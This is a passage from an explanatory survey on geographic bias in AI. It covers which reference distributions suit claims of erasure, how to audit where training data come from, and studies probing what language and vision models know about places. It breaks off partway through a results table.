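In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) dispute the 2023 standard. (This is a different Liu from the one who works on geographic diversity.) They ask why the probabilities should match each country's population instead of, say, its share of the model's users. They also find it unclear whether the test measures the erasure of Pakistan or of English speakers in Pakistan. They think anyone claiming erasure has to describe a better alternative and say which unjust pattern it would avoid repeating.

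Setting each place's share by population can be defended for the prompt "I live in", because English speakers picked at random would name each place in proportion to how many of them live there. That argument doesn't apply to "Name a country" or "Which city should I visit?", which are not statements about the speaker.

Some complaints about erasure don't need a reference distribution. Liu, Goel and colleagues give the example of a news summary that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" when it could have said that police shot and killed him. A reader can see that the second wording is better without counting anything. Similarly, a critic can show what is wrong with a description of Mogadishu that covers only the civil war by writing a better one. Reference distributions are for claims about how often or how well a model represents places compared with one another.

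### Expected users

A developer usually knows roughly where its users are, and users are the ones who suffer when the model fails. Each place's share of expected users is therefore an obvious standard for equal service, especially for a product with a limited market. It is a poor standard for recognition, because developers also owe recognition to people who don't use their models.

The main problem is that people may use AI less because it serves them badly. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared 147 economies using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. The share was 9.9% in countries whose main language has little digital text and 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age removed most of the gap, leaving about 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that usage in these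 countries would be around a fifth higher without the language problem. That increase is uncertain, with a range from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods used could not quite rule out no effect.

Even a moderate correction to the user figures can change whether a place seems to get too many mentions or too few. Suppose half of Inland's potential users stay away because the model handles their language badly. If they all joined, Inland's share of users would rise from 20% to 33%. Its 30% share of mentions, which seemed too large against the original 20%, would then be slightly too small.

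Low internet access also distorts user counts. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), from the same Microsoft lab, puts AI use at 12% of Zambia's population but 34% of Zambians with internet access. The figures for Pakistan are 10% and 33%. In 15 economies with low internet access, average use among connected people was 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere, so the small number of users in those economies doesn't indicate a lack of interest.

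Logs of what people type have a similar flaw. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found that English conversations were over-represented where AI models served the main local languages poorly. A developer who treated those logs as a record of demand would conclude that people there wanted English.

Using current users as the standard can also make the problem worse over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes this mathematically. A developer who minimises average error has little reason to fix errors that affect a small group. Some of its members leave, so the group counts for even less in the next round. Minimising the error of the worst-served group should counteract this, if better service keeps people from leaving. An evaluator who bases the standard on users should therefore estimate how many people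 would use the model if it worked equally well for everyone, and report the assumptions behind the estimate.

### The setting of intended use in EU law

The EU's AI Act takes a related approach for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring and AI safety components in products such as toys and lifts. Article 10(4) requires training, validation and testing data to take into account, "to the extent required by the intended purpose", features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system is meant to be used. Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative (European Commission, *Article 10*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026).

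A hiring tool meant for Portugal therefore needs data suited to Portugal, and its developer owes nothing under this article to job applicants in Peru. The article sets no numerical shares and doesn't require equal accuracy across regions. It doesn't cover foundation models themselves, which fall under the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, but it can matter once a developer builds a high-risk system on one. Under Article 42(1), regulators presume that a system meets the geographical requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting, according to the European Commission's *Article 42* page. It is less clear how this applies to a system built on a model trained on text from across the web.

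The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before the duty applies are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

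Because the provider states the system's intended purpose, it can avoid the duty towards a region by not offering the system there. That may be reasonable for a hiring tool, but it leaves people who would have liked a service that worked for them without one.

### The real number of instances

For a request like "Name a fjord", a country's population and number of users don't seem relevant. A better standard is its share of the world's fjords. Norway should get a large share and Chad none, however many people live in Chad. For "Name a country", the same standard gives equal shares, because each country is one instance.

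Counting instances fits the argument about shared knowledge, because it gives readers a more accurate picture of the world. It also fits the idea that a model should cover everything a category includes. Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest using measures of geographic diversity to describe reality as well as a model's output. The two could have the same diversity score but different shares for individual places, so an evaluator would still have to compare those shares.

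The counts depend on a definition and a list. Someone has to decide how large a pond must be to count as a lake, and a list with more detail for Europe than for Africa would build that bias into the standard. Even a perfect list would not reflect how much each instance matters to people. Nearly empty parts of northern Canada would get much of the attention to lakes, while Lake Victoria, which millions of people depend on, would count as one lake.

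### Need

A standard based on need gives more to places where extra effort would help people most. It fits the arguments for giving priority to the worst off and extra weight to misrepresented groups. In the three-region example, the model is 50% accurate for Inland, 80% for Plains and 90% for Coast. If everybody asks one question, then out of every 100 people across the three regions, 30 in Inland, six in Plains and one in Coast would get a wrong answer. If need is measured by wrong answers, Inland should get 81% of the effort to improve the model, well above its 60% share of the population.

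*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) compares how many speakers each language has with how many AI models it has on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and calls for needs-based allocation. Among languages with at least one model, those with ten times as many speakers tended to have only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. The researchers argue that another English model adds little, while the same effort could give speakers of an unserved language something they don't have at all. However, these counts don't show whether the models work.

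Occhini and colleagues propose guiding allocation with an index of readiness, which combines existing AI resources with digital infrastructure and social and economic conditions. They designed it to find communities with unused capacity. But a community without electricity or written texts may need help most and be least ready to use a language model, so following the index alone could leave it waiting indefinitely.

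Need also doesn't help much in deciding how often a chatbot should mention each country. Poor countries don't obviously benefit from being named more often, and they may be worse off if the mentions are mostly about their poverty. Need is better suited to dividing a budget for data collection or repairs, and the shares should change as the work succeeds.

### One model, several standards

People ask foundation models for many kinds of things, so a single reference distribution for a whole model makes little sense. For the same chatbot, an evaluator could reasonably weight places equally when a teacher asks for a country, by their number of fjords when someone asks for a fjord, and by population when averaging the accuracy of its medical advice.

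The freedom to choose a standard is easy to abuse. The developer of the three-region model would like to report 0.03 nats, measured against users, while a critic would rather report 0.28, measured against population. Evaluators should choose and defend a standard before they see the results, then show the results under the main alternatives too. If a place falls short under all of them, the finding is fairly secure, though no region in the three-region example does.

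## Checking which places the training data come from

Evaluators can carry out a data audit before anyone trains a model on the data. They work out which place each item belongs to, count the items from each place, compare the counts with a reference distribution of the people or places the model should serve, and report how many items they couldn't locate.

The question of whether the data are "representative" is too vague. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out that the word can mean typical, proportionate to a population, or just inclusive. A dataset with one photograph from every country would be inclusive but not proportionate.

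### Development sample and use population

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) call the data used to build a model the "development sample", and the people or things the model is used on after release the "use population". Representation bias occurs when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then works badly for part of the use population. Counting images can therefore reveal sampling bias, but finding representation bias also requires testing the model.

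Representation bias can arise because the collection method misses people, as when medical data on an infectious disease cover only those who seemed ill enough for further screening. Suresh and Guttag note in an earlier version of the paper that it can also occur when the data match the population, because a small group's proportional share may be too few examples to learn from. A million photographs distributed in proportion to the world's population would include only about 70 from Malta.

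Auditors often have to work out the use population themselves. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented their sources in a form that outsiders could inspect. They also mentioned intended users or uses, but none did so in a form that outsiders could check.

### Locating each item

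Satellite images and some photographs come with coordinates, but most web pages and online pictures don't. For those, auditors rely mainly on place names, web addresses and language.

Place names are often ambiguous. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, note that "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in Britain or the United States. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the place names in a caption. They then retrieved similar names from GeoNames, a worldwide database of places, and had the model choose a country. On 5,000 web captions they had labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the true locations (recall), and 91% of its answers were right (precision).

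An older type of software, which tags names in text, had a recall of 57% on the same captions. On sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana and Tajikistan, its recall was only 21%, while the new method reached 91%. These sentences came from Wikipedia rather than from captions, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an auditor who used the tagger could easily conclude that such countries were rarer in the data than they were.

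A web address ending in .jp suggests Japan, but one ending in .com could belong to anybody. A page's language is useful when most speakers of that language live in one country, as with Japanese, but a Spanish page could come from any of about twenty countries. Spelling and date formats can help distinguish varieties of English, though they can also mislead. Nayeem and Rafiei found mostly American conventions in all 11 text benchmarks, but when they left out spelling, the American share in a set of school science questions was only 22.5%, probably because science questions use metric units.

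Items that an auditor can't locate limit what the counts can show. If the auditor locates a fraction c of the items, and a place accounts for a fraction s of those, then its share of the whole dataset is at least c × s and at most c × s + (1 − c). In the three English-language collections that Basu and colleagues studied, 55 to 58% of captions gave no usable location. The percentage varied by subject, and in one collection it was 83% for captions about kitchens and 17% for captions about hotels. Hotels have to advertise where they are, while people who photograph their own kitchens have little reason to mention the country. The located captions may therefore over-represent places that people visit.

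### Where an item was made, what it shows and who made it

A photograph of a market in Bamako, taken by a French tourist and posted on an American website, could be counted as Malian, French or American. The auditor should classify it by what it shows if the model has to recognise Malian goods, and by where the photographer is from if the complaint is that models repeat outsiders' views of Mali.

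*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for auditing image datasets and tests it on a large collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries. The researchers estimated that visitors had taken most of the photographs from about 47% of those countries. They identified visitors by the language and content of the tags, which they call an imperfect proxy because locals may also write in English. The tool found no notable difference in appearance between visitors' and locals' photographs, so the 47% figure doesn't show that visitors gave a distorted picture.

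Material about a region can be more common than material from it. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets in which data from South America made up less than 0.2% on average. Basu and colleagues found that 1.8% of English captions with an identified location were about South American countries. The two audits covered different datasets, so the distinction between where data come from and what they are about explains at most part of the difference.

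Auditors can also count the pages that particular producers publish. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) looks for state media in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. State media produced 0.2 to 0.5% of the English pages in each crawl from 2013 to 2020. The share of these state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent ones, rose from a little over a third in 2014 to about two-thirds in 2020. An audit that counted pages only by subject would miss this change, because it would count a page about Paris as French no matter who wrote it.

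### The 2017 audit

Shankar and colleagues audited ImageNet and Open Images, two datasets commonly used to train image classifiers. They inferred which countries images came from using web addresses and surrounding text.

| Share of located images | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 32% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images images that researchers could trace to a country. But they could trace only about 2 million of the dataset's 9 million images, and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's. By the formula above, the American share of all Open Images could be anywhere from 7% to 85%. The extremes are unlikely, but the counts alone can't rule them out.

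To test models on pictures from elsewhere, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures for given labels, from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the pictures for "groom, bridegroom" as chain mail, and sometimes as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment. In every case the researchers checked, the face mattered most to the classifier, not the clothes. In a separate test, a classifier trained on Open Images had consistently high confidence for pictures of American bridegrooms, but its confidence varied much more for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

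The test may have understated the problem. The participants in Hyderabad used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so they may not have seen the pictures that classifiers find hardest. The researchers also counted countries in a 2011 release of ImageNet with 14 million images, while the classifier was trained on a 2012 release with 1.2 million. They didn't retrain a classifier on balanced data, so they didn't show that the imbalance they found caused the classifier's failures. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues still describe this evidence as preliminary.

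### Audits of current datasets

Collections of captioned images are still heavily skewed geographically. Basu and colleagues studied three of them, including a version of LAION, the collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. They sampled English captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a classifier to discard pictures that didn't show the thing in the caption. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures they could locate, and all of Africa for 3.8%. For captions in other languages, the most common countries were mostly ones where the language is spoken. South America's share was 26.4% for Spanish captions, for example. An audit of English data is therefore of little use for judging a model that also learned from other languages.

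For eight of the 20 things, the researchers could compare LAION with real-world numbers, such as how many houses each country has. They called a country underrepresented if its real share was more than 1.5 times its share of the pictures. On average, 34% of countries were underrepresented and 32% were overrepresented by the same factor. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

Nayeem and Rafiei audited five collections and found them less concentrated, with the top three countries supplying between 27% and 38% of the captions that could be located. They matched captions against a list of names instead of using a language model, and didn't limit the audit to 20 things. In both audits, a country's share rose with the size of its economy, with correlations of about 0.8.

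In a collection called CC12M, Basu and colleagues found that the United States and Britain were the most common countries, while Nayeem and Rafiei found Iceland first, with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated content or quirks of the captions may be responsible. Their matching method may also explain the result. It did not distinguish capital letters from lowercase ones, and their list included country names in German, in which Iceland is "Island". Unless they excluded that word, English captions about islands would have counted as Iceland. Captions about china plates could likewise have counted as China, which came third. An auditor should read a sample of the matches for any country with a surprising share.

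*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorts the web pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor by region, using their web addresses, and by cultural topic. It finds some text for every combination of region and topic, but some regions have more than 100 times as much as others. Tests are missing for 21% of the combinations, so evaluators couldn't easily tell whether a model had learned anything from the pages in them.

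It is harder to tell where medical images come from. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed datasets with at least 10,000 images each, about 74 million images in total, and found no African datasets of that size. More than half of the images are in datasets that combine several countries, which its map leaves out. Most of the rest come from a single British eye dataset with 26.5 million images. The 10,000-image threshold also excludes smaller collections, which may be all that some countries have.

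### Whether more data closes the gap

If poor results in Africa come from a shortage of African images, a big enough dataset might solve the problem, since even a small share of two billion images is a lot. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 98 vision models, some trained on up to two billion images. It used Dollar Street and GeoDE to measure the gap between each model's accuracy on European and African photographs.

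On Dollar Street, models that did better on ImageNet had larger gaps, from about 5 percentage points for the weakest models to about 19 for the strongest. Accuracy rose on both continents, but almost twice as fast in Europe. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because a model that fails nearly everywhere can't have a large gap. The gap grew only from 14.5 points for ResNets, an older family of models, to 17 for the best version of CLIP. On GeoDE, the gap between continents grew from 5 to 6.5 points for the same models, and across all the models, better results on standard tests didn't predict the size of the gap. So the finding that disparities tripled depends on one dataset and on including very weak models, but neither dataset suggests that general progress was closing the gap.

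Training on more images didn't close the gap either. The average gap on Dollar Street seemed to grow with the size of the training set, though the results varied too much for a firm conclusion. Household income doesn't fully explain the gap. In the two income quartiles reported, one version of CLIP still had gaps of 6.6 and 8.7 points between European and African households.

The mix of images mattered more than the number. Richards and colleagues trained a model further on Dollar Street photographs, keeping the total number fixed while raising the share from Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100%. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. In another experiment, they retrained only the last layer of a model on Dollar Street:

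| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Gap on Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Accuracy on GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Gap on GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Some of the improvement on Dollar Street probably came from learning its labels. To test models trained on ImageNet, the researchers had to translate Dollar Street's labels into ImageNet's, so "source of heat" became "space heater" and "roof" became "tile roof". A model that recognised an open fire or a thatched roof would still have been marked wrong. The improvement on GeoDE, whose photographs the model hadn't trained on, is more convincing.

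These vision models are several generations old, but newer work on language models also suggests that scale isn't enough. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts from Wikipedia and finds that models of every family and size do worst on African and Asian content. It attributes this to training data with too little about those continents. But 78% of its questions are about North America, so it tests the other continents with far fewer questions, which may also be harder.

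As with the houses in Malawi, more data helps only if a shortage of data caused the problem. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a hiring model rates women too low because the human ratings it learned from were unfair, so adding women's résumés would not fix the problem. Even when there is a shortage, another billion photographs from the same websites may include many more of American kitchens and hardly any of kitchens in Chad.

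### Choosing the sample deliberately

Developers who train models on satellite data have images of nearly everywhere, with coordinates, but can't train on all of them, so they have to choose how to sample. If they drew points at random from the Earth's surface, about 71% would fall on water. If they sampled by population, the model would see many cities and few deserts. A third option is stratified sampling, which divides the world into groups, such as climate zones or types of land cover, and draws a set number of images from each. The right choice depends on the model's purpose. A model for mapping crops, for example, needs images of farmland.

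Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Diverse and Representative Global Pretraining Datasets for Remote Sensing Foundation Models* that pretraining on satellite images without a careful sampling strategy is inefficient and can produce biased models. They call for diversity in time and in how the images were taken, as well as in location. Wang and colleagues report that in driving footage, snow appears in 10% of the images from New York but 0.3% of those from Northern California. Training a model only on summer footage from New York would not prepare it for winter there.

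Developers can change the mix of web data by repeating items. If pages from Africa make up 1% of a collection, a developer who wants 5% can use each of those pages about five times as often as the others. This is cheap but adds no new information. Collecting new material costs more, and Wang and colleagues recommend getting it from people who live in the underrepresented places.

Some evidence suggests that data selection helps. Richards and colleagues found that DINOv2, a medium-sized model trained on automatically selected data, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. But DINOv2 still had a large gap on Dollar Street, and its training data isn't the only way it differs from the other models.

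### Limits of data audits

Auditors can usually examine only open datasets. Basu and colleagues note that the image generators DALL·E and Imagen were trained on closed datasets. They think it reasonable to expect some overlap with open datasets, but don't know how far their findings apply.

Developers also change the data before training. Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, and developers generally filter out duplicates and unwanted content. If a filter discards more pages from Nigeria than from Canada, an audit of the unfiltered archive will overstate Nigeria's share. The auditor should count what remains after filtering and weight each item by how often it is used in training.

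Even accurate counts don't measure how varied a place's items are. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which works much like the effective number of places. A hundred identical pictures score 1, and a hundred completely different ones score 100. Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was only moderate, averaging 0.54 in LAION. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because most of the Norwegian pictures showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. The Mexican pictures covered more themes, including police and migrants, so a more varied set of pictures isn't always more flattering.

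A model may also fail to reproduce the variety in its training data. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION, to generate 250 pictures for each combination of a thing and a country, such as a car in India. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. This may be partly because the generated pictures were often close-ups, while people photograph things in many settings. But the generated Indian cars also tended to look old and dilapidated, while those in real photographs were much more varied.

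## Testing what a model has learned about places

A data audit covers what a model could have learned, so evaluators have to probe the trained model to find out what it did learn. They can ask it questions (a behavioural probe) or decode its activations. Most of the earlier studies listed in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) used only one of these methods.

### Asking questions

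Early behavioural probes were fill-in-the-blank sentences. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues give the example "Paris is the capital of ___", where the model should fill in "France". Chatbots follow instructions, so evaluators can now ask them which country Paris is the capital of, then compare accuracy between regions.

A right answer shows that the model can produce a fact when asked that question. It may have memorised the fact, worked it out from clues in the question or, in a multiple-choice test, guessed. An answer marked wrong is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the fact, have misread the question or have given a correct answer in a form that the scorer rejects.

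The result can also depend on how the question identifies the place. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 2,000 populated locations on properties such as temperature and population density, then compared the rankings with real data. All six were "decision models", which give a probability for each answer on a list instead of writing text. When the models got only a latitude and longitude, five of them ranked the locations poorly by population density, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40. Their correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 when they got place names instead. An evaluator who used only coordinates would have concluded that these five models knew little about where people live. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reached 0.70 from coordinates alone.

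### Decoding activations

The best-known probe of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. For each layer of the model, this gave them a list of several thousand numbers per place. They then fitted a linear formula to predict where the place is:

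latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

Here the a's are the activations. The weights (the w's) and the constant b are chosen by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A second formula predicts longitude. The researchers tested both formulas on places they hadn't used for fitting. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average location. The formulas for the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91.

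This may not mean that the model has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it might encode only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's position from the coordinates used to fit it, and place every town near the middle of its country. To check, they left out whole countries while fitting the probe. They measured its error as the share of other places whose predicted locations fell closer to the true spot, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but the wrong position, which they considered weak evidence that the model encodes space itself.

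In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) is more sceptical. He repeated the test with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers summarising which words tend to appear near a given word. Each word's list is the same regardless of context. Although no network processes the name, these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79.

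Barenholtz also calculated that always guessing the average position of places in the correct country would give an R² of at least 0.96, so a high R² requires little more than getting the country right. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When he left out a whole continent, every set of numbers he tried predicted its places worse than guessing their average position. In an earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that static word vectors often gave smaller errors than the language models of the time.

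Decoding can show that a model's activations carry information about roughly where a place is. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it answers a question. Decoding also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't do it with most commercial models.

### Decoding error by region

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* compared decoding errors between regions for models from 2023 and earlier, using nearly the same list of places. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. For one model, Pythia-1B, errors were large in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. A place's population made no difference to its error. Errors tended to be smaller in countries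 whose names appeared more often in the training data, though the correlation was mild.

The study concludes that larger models are more geographically biased, because the Gini coefficient of their errors is higher. This coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, depends on ratios. If the errors for two regions fell from 10 and 30 to 2 and 22, it would rise by two-thirds even though the gap stayed at 20. The finding that gaps between continents persisted is therefore more useful than the finding that inequality grew.

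Some of the regional pattern may also come from the probe. Ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location, which causes the largest errors for places far from it, such as New Zealand. Gurnee and Tegmark also kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. If most of these places were in a few regions, the probe had more examples to learn from there. An evaluator could reduce this problem by fitting the probe on the same number of places from each region.

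### The 2024 geo-guessing experiment

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran a behavioural probe on GPT-4. They wanted to test geographic features other than cities and countries, and to ask about the features themselves instead of facts like their population.

They took the features from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only those with an English abstract (a short summary) that mentioned the feature's name. In each abstract, they replaced the name with "XX" and told the model: "Return only the name of XX in the given paragraph." They gave the model no list of possible answers and set the temperature to zero. For one of the bays, the right answer was "Gulf of Thailand".

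They gave this task to the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version with images, both trained on data up to April 2023. Each version's score was the percentage of features it named correctly.

| Type of feature | Number tested | Text-only version | Version with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valleys | 15 | 20% | 27% |
| Bays | 40 | 55% | 47.5% |
| Seas | 152 | 51% | 46% |
| World Heritage Sites | 981 | 38% | 31% |

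Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 may encode too little knowledge about all four types. They thought the training data probably included DBpedia, in which case the model had already seen the answers.

For the World Heritage Sites, they also compared countries that had more than ten sites in the data:

| Country | Text-only version | Version with images |
|---|---|---|
| France | 50% | 20% |
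| India | 47% | 41% |
| China | 39% | 33% |
| Italy | 38% | 29% |
| Belgium | 33% | 25% |
| Spain | 31% | 31% |
| Germany | 23% | 23% |
| Japan | 19% | 13% |
| Switzerland | 17% | 17% |
| Chile | 7% | 7% |

For the two versions, the gaps between UNESCO's five regions were 13 and 11 points, much smaller than the gaps of 43 and 34 points between countries. Gaps often shrink when averages cover larger areas.

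### How much the geo-guessing scores can support

The valley scores of 20% and 27% are three and four correct answers out of 15. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 45% and 11% to 52%, so the experiment can't show which version knew more about valleys. The 15 valleys are also just the ones that DBpedia had labelled as valleys and described in a usable way, not a random sample of the world's valleys. The difference for World Heritage Sites is more reliable, because the text-only version named about 70 more of them.

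The text-only version scored 40% for Africa and 36% for Europe and North America. Most people would expect the reverse from a model trained mainly on Western text. If about 100 of the sites were African, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't know African sites better. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that it knew them worse.

The choice of sites may also have made the questions about some regions easier. English speakers are likely to have heard of a site with an English abstract. If only the famous African sites have one, but many minor European churches and town halls do, the African questions will be easier on average. Testing models on every site on UNESCO's own list would avoid this, though someone would have to write the missing descriptions.

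Chile's 7%, which probably represents one correct answer out of 14 or 15, illustrates a related problem. Chile had only seven sites on UNESCO's list at the time, so DBpedia must have listed parts of sites separately. Many of the entries may have been the wooden churches of Chiloé, 16 of which form a single World Heritage Site. Failing to tell these churches apart is very different from not knowing Easter Island.

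The abstracts can also reveal the answer. Someone with an atlas could identify the Gulf of Thailand from a paragraph that named the countries around it, without having memorised anything about the gulf. If abstracts about some regions contain more clues than others, part of the difference between regions may come from how people write about them. Removing all other place names from the abstracts and repeating the test would show how much these clues affect the results.

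Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sometimes repeated another name from the paragraph, which would mean it failed to follow the task. A model that answered "Gulf of Siam", an older name for the Gulf of Thailand, might also be marked wrong. The researchers used only one wording of the instruction, so the scores are best read as how often GPT-4 retrieved a name under that wording. They suggest letting the model look up features in DBpedia, which might raise the scores without changing what it has learned.

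### Asking the same question about every country

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, avoided some of these problems by asking the same questions about every country. They chose 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, and asked 20 models released in 2023 for each country's figure. This came to 2,225 questions per model. They scored each answer by its relative error:

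error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's figure and b is the World Bank's, averaged over three years. If the real unemployment rate is 4% and the model's answer is 5%, the error is 1/5, or 0.2. The error is 0 for an exact answer and can't exceed 1.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. Low-income countries also had about 1.5 times the error of high-income ones, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income. All 20 models showed regional gaps. These results are much better evidence of a general pattern than the geo-guessing experiment, because they cover more models and nearly every country.

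But the same question can be harder for some countries than for others. Without any information about individual countries, a model could answer 100% for access to electricity everywhere, which would be almost exactly right for Canada and badly wrong for Chad. Part of the gap may therefore exist because figures for rich countries are easier to guess. The World Bank's North America also includes only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, so its average depends on very few countries. The researchers dropped about 11% of responses because they couldn't extract a number from them, which could affect the comparison if those responses were mostly about certain regions.

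Studies using other kinds of question found similar patterns. *TiEBe* (2025) has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models tended to score higher on questions about regions with higher GDP and human development. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

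Exceptions to a regional pattern can reflect a test's design more than real differences between regions. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on recovering the paths of journeys and found that several did far worse in Africa than in North America. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, but most of the journeys there were on hiking trails in Bhutan. *ListQA* found the worst results for Africa and Asia but put South America among the best regions, so its results don't fit a simple division between North and South.

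### Ratings of places and their wealth

In 2024, Manvi and colleagues asked language models to rate locations from 0.0 to 9.9, both on measurable things like infant mortality and on the morality, intelligence and attractiveness of their residents. The questions about residents have no correct answers, so an unbiased model should rate every place the same or at random. Instead, models gave lower ratings to places with worse socioeconomic conditions, including most of Africa, with correlations of up to 0.70.

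These ratings test what a model associates with a place, rather than its factual accuracy. A model could answer every factual question about Niger correctly and still rate its people as less intelligent. Forcing a model to give a number may produce a judgement that it would never produce unprompted. But people use models to score and sort things, and the same associations could affect those scores.

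Wongso and colleagues repeated the test in November 2026, using the same 2,000 locations. All six decision models gave lower ratings to poorer places, on all five subjective topics and whether the question used coordinates, place names or both. They measured the bias with a score that Manvi and colleagues had devised:

B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and α is the share of questions the model answered. A negative score means the model tended to give poorer places lower ratings.

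When the question gave the most information about each location, GPT-6 Luna's score for intelligence was −0.05, while the other five models scored between −0.45 and −0.84. GPT-6 Luna looks almost unbiased mainly because it rated nearly every place about 5.0, but its ratings still followed infant mortality. Suppose two models both have a correlation of −0.6 and answer every question, but one model's ratings are typically 1 point from their average and the other's only 0.1. Their scores would be −0.6 and −0.06, even if they ranked all 2,000 places identically. An employer ranking applicants by location would then get the same order from either model. Evaluators should therefore report the correlation alongside the score, as Wongso and colleagues recommend.

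GPT-6 Luna also refused 8.8% of the questions about intelligence. The formula reduces the bias score when a model refuses, which makes sense if refusing is the right response. But if a model refused only for some regions, its remaining answers would no longer cover the same places as another model's.

### Separating knowledge from language

A model may fail a question about Ghana in Twi because it doesn't know the answer or because its Twi is poor. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tried to separate these causes. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school exams, professional qualifications and licence tests. They paired each question with an English translation and sorted the questions into four types:

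- The answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- The answer depends on the country, as with speed limits.
- The question is about a particular region, but the answer is widely documented, as with major historical events.
- The question is about a particular region, and the answer is found mainly in local sources, as with folk practices and traditional instruments.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language, followed by the percentage in English. Each is an average across languages.

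| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 |
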